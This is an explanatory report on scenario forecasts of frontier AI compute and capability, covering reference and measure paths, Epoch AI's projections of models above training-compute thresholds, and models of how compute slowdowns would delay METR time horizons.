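# Scenario forecasts of frontier AI compute and deployment, with and without safety measures

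## How a forecast with and without a safety measure is built

Scenario forecasts of frontier AI describe how the most capable AI systems might develop over the coming years under different assumptions about some input to their development. That input is usually compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models. Some analysts start from investment in data centres, or from how quickly firms and the public adopt AI. Several of these forecasts also include a safety measure, meaning a rule, agreement or company decision meant to lower the risk from AI, such as a cap on research compute or a treaty between the United States and China. The analyst forecasts the future without the measure and with it, and treats the difference as the measure's effect.

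Climate researchers used this method long before anyone applied it to AI. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, lists purposes for emissions scenarios that date from a 1994 evaluation. Two of them are to describe futures in which governments take no specific action on emissions and futures in which they do. The IPCC's glossaries also define much of the vocabulary that AI forecasters need.

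### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or range that can be checked against events. A scenario is a worked-out path that follows if stated assumptions hold, and it need not have a probability. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely", so the same line on a chart can be either, depending on what its maker claims for it. Events that take another course refute a forecast but not a scenario, which fails if its assumptions contradict one another or if the outcome does not follow from them.

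Documents often combine features of scenarios and forecasts. A glossary from the IPCC's *Working Group II* notes that a range of scenarios with probabilities attached arguably needs its own name, as something between the two. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also falls between them, because it is a story with two endings whose stated goal is predictive accuracy.

A recommended plan starts with a future to reach or avoid and works backwards to the actions that would bring it about or prevent it. The IPCC calls scenarios of this type normative. One example is *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". If governments ignore the plan, that does not show it to be mistaken. But the plan still contains a conditional prediction that these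 actions would have this result, and a critic can challenge that.

Comparing two scenarios can help a decision-maker even if nobody predicts either one, because the decision depends on the difference an action would make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. They write that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the timeline would change under a different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenario.

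The future without the measure is the reference path, and the future with it, everything else supposedly unchanged, is the measure path. The IPCC (2014) describes its own reference paths as "counterfactual constructions" and says outright that they are not predictions. There is also some hope that errors will cancel. An analyst who is too optimistic about how quickly companies can build data centres will make both paths too fast, and the gap between them may survive the mistake. (Whether it does depends on the arithmetic, as the worked example shows.)

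An AI forecaster has to decide which existing safety measures and commitments to include in the reference path. The IPCC's baselines leave out new climate policy but keep whatever governments have already enacted or planned. If an AI reference path assumes that companies will keep the safety commitments they have already made, a new rule will appear to achieve less than if the path assumes no restraint.

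### From a driver to an outcome

The analyst first chooses a driver, the input whose future path will vary. A good driver has a measurable past and affects the outcome fairly directly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began its 2025 scenario set with 25 candidates and kept nine. It dropped public backlash because that works mainly through other factors, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI systems can do. Compute is a popular driver because its trends are relatively dependable. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals and predictions of a specific year as weak ones, though they add that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability.

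Forecasters next set the growth paths, typically a low, a middle and a high one. CFG assumed that the largest training run would grow 2.5-fold a year in the scenarios where AI progress stalls and 3.5-fold in the fastest, then lowered each rate over time to allow for limits on electricity, chip manufacturing, data and communication between chips. It did not estimate how likely each scenario was. Compounded over five years without any slowing, 2.5-fold annual growth gives about a 98-fold increase and 3.5-fold growth about a 525-fold one.

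A forecaster can also calculate the driver by multiplying separate factors. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5x a year, so that company's compute will grow about 3.4x a year. Splitting the number this way makes it easier to criticise, because a reader can accept one factor and reject the other.

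The analyst then links the driver to an outcome with a formula or a story. A formula turns a growth rate into a date, or a count of models above some size, and anyone can rerun it with other inputs. In a story, the analyst reasons year by year about what companies and governments would do. A story can include elections, espionage and panic, for which no one has a usable equation, but it is hard to tell afterwards which step most affected the conclusion.

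The analyst adds the safety measure only after building the reference path. The measure has to act on something specific: the growth rate of the driver, a ceiling on it, the share that goes to one use, or the date at which a company may start. Everything else should stay as it was on the reference path. This is simple with a formula, where the analyst changes one term, but nearly impossible in a story, because a treaty that slows AI also changes what rivals, investors and voters do next, and the writer has to invent those reactions.

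The analyst can then report the comparison as a delay in years, as the gap between the two paths at a fixed date, or as a slowdown factor, which is how many times longer the same gain in capability takes with the measure than without it. CFG considers the relative movement of its scenarios more informative than any single figure in them.

### What the compute figures count

Several quantities go by the name of compute, and a measure that restricts one may leave the others alone.

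Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a particular model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By convention, the count leaves out much of the work. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises against including versions and branches that the developer later discards. R&D compute is broader and covers experiments, synthetic data, automated research and models that are never released to the public, as well as the final training run.

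Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclosed the spending, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Final runs' share of computing operations could be higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, a limit on the size of the final run would directly affect only a small part of these companies' R&D compute spending.

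Inference compute is the compute used to run a model after training. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer, for example when AI agents write code or run experiments for the next model. Internal inference therefore overlaps with R&D compute. Because a company can move chips from one use to another, a forecast that tracks only total compute may miss the effect of a rule on research.

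While FLOP measure the amount of computation done, H100-equivalents measure the capacity to do it, by converting every AI chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a processor widely used in 2023 and 2024. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s. Real performance can fall short of this peak. The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s when Epoch AI published *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the operational supply at the end of 2025. At the 40 percent efficiency that Dean assumes, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, CFG uses an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26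 FLOP for Grok 3, a large model of early 2025.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP using that method counts as 2 × 10^26 FLOP using the old one. Effective compute can therefore keep rising after hardware growth stops.

The time horizon measures capability, so it counts as an outcome. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards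 the end.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI will reach some capability once training compute has grown 100-fold. The case is invented, but the size of the step is realistic: OpenAI has historically raised training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, with GPT-5 the exception. If compute multiplies by *g* every year, the wait in years is

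T = ln(100) / ln(*g*).

With growth of 4x a year, the wait is 3.3 years. A safety measure that cuts growth to 2x a year extends the wait to 6.6 years, so the delay is 3.3 years and the slowdown factor is 2.

Suppose next that the analyst had the driver wrong and compute would have grown 3x a year without the measure. The effect on the comparison depends on how the measure works. If it halves the logarithmic growth rate, as the cut from 4x to 2x did, each year's multiplier becomes the square root of what it would have been, and 3x falls to 1.73x. The wait is then 4.2 years without the measure and 8.4 years with it. The slowdown factor is still 2, because the error lengthens both waits in the same proportion, but the delay rises from 3.3 years to 4.2, so an official who had planned on 3.3 years would have underestimated it.

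The measure may instead be a fixed cap of 2x a year, regardless of what companies would otherwise have done. The wait under the measure then stays at 6.6 years while the reference wait grows to 4.2, so the delay shrinks to about 2.5 years and the factor falls to 1.6. The same mistake about the driver therefore makes the estimated delay too small under one kind of measure and too large under the other, and under the cap it also makes the factor wrong.

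In another variant, capability depends on effective compute, and the analyst assumes that the measure leaves algorithmic progress unchanged. If better algorithms contribute 3x a year on top of the original 4x from hardware, effective compute grows 12x a year on the reference path and 6x under the measure.

| Case | Growth per year without and with the measure | Years to 100-fold without and with it | Delay in years | Slowdown factor |
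|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 4x and 2x | 3.3 and 6.6 | 3.3 | 2 |
| True reference growth 3x, logarithmic rate halved | 3x and 1.73x | 4.2 and 8.4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| True reference growth 3x, growth capped at 2x | 3x and 2x | 4.2 and 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Algorithms add 3x a year on both paths | 12x and 6x | 1.9 and 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

*Delays and factors use the unrounded waiting times.*

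The last row assumes that the measure would not slow algorithmic progress, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute, so a measure that restricts compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. If it halved the logarithmic rate of both, the factor would return to 2. Much of the possible disagreement about such a measure is over where the factor falls between 1.4 and 2, and a more careful hardware forecast would not settle it.

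### Questions for any such comparison

A forecast should specify the quantity that drives it and who can observe that quantity. For example, the number of chips Nvidia has sold is much easier to check than the share of its chips that a company uses for internal research.

A forecast needs to specify what the measure changes, because "slower development" is too vague to calculate with. In the example, a halved growth rate and a fixed cap gave different delays, though both could be called a limit on compute growth.

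An analyst might hold algorithmic progress and the behaviour of companies outside the agreement fixed across both forecasts, but the safety measure could change either one.

As long as nobody adopts the safety measure, the reference path may be simple to test by waiting and comparing the driver with its predicted value. Once somebody adopts it, the reference path describes what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. The delay therefore cannot be measured directly, because it is the difference between that path and the observed one.

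## Three investment paths and the number of models above a compute threshold

A law that applies only to the most powerful AI models needs a way to identify them, and several lawmakers have chosen training compute. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. American bills often use a high training threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A fixed threshold is easy to write into law, but more models pass it as training runs grow. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model past 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 such models by June 2025, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. The number of models a regulator can examine depends on its staff, so lawmakers need some idea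 of how the count will grow.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a formula to estimate how many "notable" models will exceed a given amount of training compute, starting from investment in the computing cluster behind the largest training run. A model is notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, cost a lot to train, or had wide use or historical importance. Epoch AIModelled conservative, median and aggressive investment paths to 2030, focusing on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. The projected number of notable models above that threshold by 2030 is 61 on the conservative path, 235 on the median path and 528 on the aggressive path.

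### From the largest training run to a count

Epoch AI first estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in the cluster (chips, servers, switches and cables) by the computing speed that a dollar buys and by the length of the run. As a rough example for early 2025, $3 billion buys about 83,000 H100s at $36,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range with servers and networking included. If each performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, the run comes to about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Grok 3. In later years, price-performance improves by about 1.3x a year and runs lengthen by about 13 percent a year, while investment depends on the path.

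This gives only the compute of the largest run. To place the other models, Epoch AI took the notable models of 2010 to 2024, expressed the compute of each as a fraction of the largest run's, and pooled the fractions into one histogram. A few models are near the top, with a long tail of smaller ones below. Epoch AI assumes future years will keep this overall shape, but adjusts the upper end so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then sets the total number of notable models for the year, draws that many from the adjusted histogram, and counts the draws above 10^26 FLOP.

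The method has six inputs. Three vary between the paths: investment in the largest run, the total number of notable models per year, and the number of models near the largest run. Price-performance, the length of the run and the historical distribution of compute are the same on every path, and uncertainty about them gives each path an 80 percent interval. The intervals do not include uncertainty about which path is right.

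| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| All notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

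On the conservative path, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they have already begun, investment levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. The median path continues past trends. On the aggressive path, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and earn trillions of dollars, and developers build faster than expected because they avoid bureaucratic delays.

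In all three paths, the number of notable models rises, although the number with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes most of the fall to gaps in its data, because a small model can take years to collect the 1,000 citations that make it notable and companies now publish less about how they train. That explanation is reasonable, but Epoch AI accepts that part of the decline may be real. A straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential, but an exponential fits better if the data start in 2000. Epoch AI used the line for its conservative path and the exponential for its median path, which explains much of the difference between their 2030 figures of 68 and 162 models.

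### Where judgement entered

On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 members of its staff to forecast two of the inputs: investment in the largest run in 2028 and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. Its chosen trajectories pass close to the average answers. Epoch AI presents this as a sign that the scenarios agree with researchers' judgement, but the staff forecasts had also helped to shape the scenarios, so the agreement is weak evidence. For the aggressive path, Epoch AI assumed that 18 percent of notable models would be near the frontier, mainly to match its staff's July 2024 forecast for a high outcome of 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

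The supply of electricity led to larger changes. Epoch AI added up the FLOP of all the models it predicted, calculated how many leading chips running all year would perform them, and converted the chips into power. In the draft, the largest cluster of 2030 cost about $300 billion on the median path and $2 trillion on the aggressive one. Both paths needed more power than seemed feasible, so Epoch AI cut the figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. With these cuts, training needs around 50 gigawatts in 2030 on the median path and 700 on the aggressive one, while Epoch AI expects all the world's AI data centres to have about 100 gigawatts. It chose $1 trillion because that just fits within the highest demand estimate it found, in a report by RAND. Even under that estimate, almost none of the power would be left for research or inference, and Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely".

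The check may have been too lenient on the median path as well. Epoch AI thought it feasible for training to take half of the 100 gigawatts, but its sum includes only the runs that produce notable models. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for about 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending. If similar shares held for electricity in 2030, 50 gigawatts of final runs would imply between 220 and 520 gigawatts of R&D compute. Spending is only a loose guide to electricity use, and the shares could change a great deal by 2030, but even the lower figure is more than twice the 100 gigawatts.

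The median path also grows more slowly than the trend it is meant to continue. According to Epoch AI, investment in the largest cluster starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and grows about 3x a year until 2030. At that rate it would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028 and reach about $730 billion at the start of 2030. The median path reaches $200 billion in five years, which takes growth of only 2.3x a year (the draft's $300 billion would have taken 2.5x). It is better understood as the trend adjusted for limited power.

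### Which inputs move the result

For its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value, held the others fixed, and recorded the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. In the first years, the number of models near the largest run strongly affects this count, because the largest run is only a few times above the threshold. By 2030 it hardly matters, because most of the models that pass 10^26 FLOP are far below the frontier. Extending the rough calculation for early 2025 gives a largest run of about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP on a $200 billion cluster.

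Over the whole period, the distribution of compute across models and the total number of models affect the predicted count more than investment does. Epoch AI compared the distributions of 2010 and 2017, which had very different shapes, and found that the choice of year can change the count by up to a factor of two. It still built the scenarios around investment because investment is easier to define and interpret as a single value. The spread from 61 to 528 models therefore reflects more than investment, since the aggressive path also has more than four times as many notable models in 2030 as the conservative one, and a much larger share of them near the frontier.

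Investment matters more at higher thresholds. The first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2027 on the aggressive path, 2028 on the median path and 2029 on the conservative path. Price-performance and the length of the training run make little difference at 10^26 FLOP, since Epoch AI is uncertain about each by a factor of only 3 to 10. It is uncertain about investment in 2030 by a factor of about 300, which is hard to reconcile with published paths that range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33.

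In an appendix, Epoch AI back-tested its forecasting model by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of the four highest thresholds. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, or by 8.5 with data only up to 2019. The larger error is still respectable, considering that the data ended before GPT-3 appeared and that developers announced about two dozen models above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. But Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of deriving compute from investment, so the step from dollars to FLOP remains untested. Both versions also predict only 2024, and the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. The back-test therefore doesn't show how well the method counts models above 10^26 FLOP.

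### Fixed and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning published a similar forecast in April 2025, about a month before Epoch AI. They expect between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by the middle of 2025. If developers kept announcing two a month, the total would be about 117 by the end of 2028, so reaching the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range would require no acceleration.

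Epoch AI starts from the largest training run, while Kumar and Manning start from the total stock of compute and divide it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI assumes how many models there will be and then works out how much compute they need in total, so it had to check its draft against the power supply. Kumar and Manning's forecast is tied to the supply of compute from the beginning, but it depends on knowing how much of the stock goes into training models, which companies seldom disclose. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so any gaps in it affect them both. Their headline numbers are not directly comparable, because Kumar and Manning's is for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 and Epoch AI's is for 10^26 FLOP in 2030.

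A regulator would face a different number of models from either of these figures. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as a separate one if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. The Act also has no test of notability. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had compute estimates. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest training run. On the median path, the 10^26 FLOP threshold would be about that far below the largest run by 2030, so 235 notable models could mean more than 900 models in all.

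A legislator could keep the number of covered models from growing by defining the threshold relative to the largest model, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning find that the number of models above a relative threshold stays roughly stable from year to year, because the threshold rises with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's median path is similar, with about 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2025 and 11 in 2030, but Epoch AI assumed those numbers, so they do not confirm Kumar and Manning's result. On Epoch AI's aggressive path, the number reaches 56. A relative threshold keeps the count steady only if compute stays about as concentrated in a few models as it has been.

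The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold also depends on what the law is for. Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. At those rates, a training run of 10^26 FLOP after five years would match a run 19 to 4,200 times larger that used the original methods. A fixed threshold keeps covering models of that size as they become more capable. A relative threshold would stop covering them once the largest models were far enough ahead, even if the smaller models were by then more dangerous than those that prompted the law. That is acceptable if the main worry is new capabilities that nobody has had time to study. It makes less sense if the worry is a specific capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, because that capability remains just as dangerous when larger models exist.

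Setting a threshold relative to the largest training run also requires knowing how large that run was. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels the estimate speculative, which in its database means the figure could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. If the estimate is right, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, would be covered. If Grok 4 took three times as much compute, GPT-5 would be exempt. OpenAI would therefore need xAI's records to work out its own obligations.

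### The count so far

The median path has about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's table of benchmarked models, which runs to June 2026, has three above that threshold: GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26), Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26) and Grok 4. Epoch AI's list from the middle of 2025 also included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, but the later table gives no figure for it. That makes three or four visible models, while even the conservative path has about 10 by the start of 2027. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6x a year from Grok 3, it would have been close to 4 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

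Some of the shortfall is probably an undercount, because Epoch AI lacks compute estimates for nearly all recent closed models. The estimates it does have are imprecise enough to change the count. The 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, but Epoch AI later raised its estimate above that. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 "Likely", which it considers accurate to within a factor of 10, so either model could be below 10^26 FLOP.

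Developers may also have trained fewer giant models than the trend implied. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points to the compute that companies now use for experiments and their investment in more efficient algorithms. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive training run. Grok 4 may have discouraged developers, because it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 even though xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model.

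Neither a lack of hardware nor a lack of money explains the low count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent efficiency, those chips could complete about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if OpenAI used them for nothing else. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest AI data centre it knows of, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. On the conservative path, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030. On the median path, it costs between $13 billion and $20 billion in autumn 2026, depending on which of the path's growth rates is used. The comparison is loose, because a site's capital cost covers more than computing hardware and Anthropic may never use the whole site for one run. Still, spending appears to be at or above the median path while the visible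 count is below the conservative one. If the true count is near the visible one, the forecast failed at the step from investment to the size of training runs, which the back-test left out.

### Three paths without a policy

None of the three paths includes a safety measure. Epoch AI states that it does not account for the effect of regulation on the number of models above a threshold, so all three are reference paths. Investment levels off in the conservative path because investors are disappointed with AI, so that path is a poor substitute for one with a safety measure. Developers under a legal limit might still have plenty of money and strong reasons to spend it on something the law does not count.

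A compute threshold can change how many models exceed it even if it doesn't limit how much compute developers may use. A developer who wants to avoid the European duties could end a training run just short of 10^25 FLOP, and if many did so, models would cluster just below the threshold. This would change the distribution of compute across models, which is one of the inputs to which the projected count is most sensitive. Epoch AI based its distribution on data from 2010 to 2024, before the European duties applied.

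An analyst could add an investment limit to this model by lowering the investment input and leaving the other five unchanged. The limit would have fairly little effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, because even a $30 billion cluster would support a training run about 250 times that size. It would mostly reduce the size of the largest models.

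## What slower growth in compute would do to AI capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use forecasts of compute to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too. Using OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

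They do not study a safety measure, but estimating the effect of a limit on compute growth requires this kind of conversion, and theirs is simple enough to check by hand.

### Why the horizon grows in proportion to compute

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y is some function F of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

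Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead because they assume compute is the bottleneck in algorithmic research.

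Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when A^β grows more slowly, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

Effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. If a company keeps dividing its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of the total, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) times that rate. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then

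growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if ε was also constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. In this model, a measure that halves hardware growth also halves algorithmic progress, so its slowdown factor is 2.

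Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and the milestone is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. Reaching it requires a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings. At the 2019–2025 pace of one doubling every seven months, that takes 35 months. If compute growth halves immediately, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 71 months, a delay of three years. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, halving compute growth would delay the milestone by only 20 months, from 20 months to 40.

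The delay also depends on when the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves only after two years, the model that starts with a 5-hour horizon has by then completed most of the doublings it needs, and the delay is about 11 months. A model that starts at 1 hour has more doublings left when growth slows, so its delay is about 28 months. Delays are also longer at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, because a model's 80 percent horizon is shorter and needs more doublings. METR fits one curve of success against task length for each model and calculates the horizon for any success rate from that curve, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

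### A test on two families of models

If ε is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

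Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R-squared of 0.906). The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

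The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the data come from only two model families, and many of the 30 points are the same models on different benchmarks. The test also applies only to the first equation. Because it compares models with the same algorithms, it can't show whether researchers would find new algorithms more slowly if they had less compute for experiments.

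Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972, and the delays became much longer. In their forecast based on OpenAI's spending, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rose from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, their main forecast understates the effect of a slowdown.

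### The forecast from OpenAI's spending

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep increasing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate OpenAI projected for 2029 to 2030. On this path, compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

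The slowdown delays the date when AI can complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029, on the old trend, to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and the evidence for the long delays is thin. The 2033 date falls after OpenAI's projection ends, so it depends on compute growing indefinitely at a rate taken from a single projected year.

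### Why compute might slow without a policy

Longer lead times are another reason, besides OpenAI's projection, to expect slower growth. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for another ten times its size. A company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of them in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. A $300 billion project would require chip manufacturers to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

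From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

If investment takes ten years instead of five to grow by the same amount, it grows half as fast. Compute growth would slow somewhat less, because chips keep getting cheaper. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, compute would still grow about 60 percent as fast as before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon would then double every 11 months instead of every seven.

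The five-year delay may be too long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a later date by letting the delays accumulate as projects grow. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI seems to use a delay of eight months per tenfold increase, and it considers four months plausible. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A company can also keep increasing the size of its training runs for a year or two after its total compute slows, by moving chips from other uses into training.

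If Epoch AI is right, the reference path for any safety measure that limits compute should include the slowdown. An analyst who extends the old trend instead will attribute to the measure a delay that construction times would have caused anyway.

### Whether software progress could outrun compute

The proportionality result depends on experiment compute being the only input to algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers, which made little difference. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, the growth of the horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI researchers could make a much larger difference, because their number and ability would increase as they improved the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this feedback.

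In their model, the horizon's growth rate would fall towards zero if companies stopped adding compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a very different result for fixed compute. They estimate that if AI had fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year.

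The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute limits how fast research can go, however many AI researchers a company runs. Davidson and Houlden assume it is exactly 1, which means there is no such limit. The research organisation Forethought, where Davidson works, calculated the limits for lower values in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

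| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x |
| 0.67 | 4x |
| 0.71 | about 6x |
| 0.83 | 32x |
| 0.87 | 102x |
| 1 | no limit |

*Labour and compute have equal weight. The elasticities are converted from the parameter ρ, as 1/(1 − ρ).*

Epoch AI argued that a software-only acceleration would soon stall, citing an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought replies that such estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that their progress would be 40 percent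 slower with a tenth of the compute, which suggests a fairly mild bottleneck.

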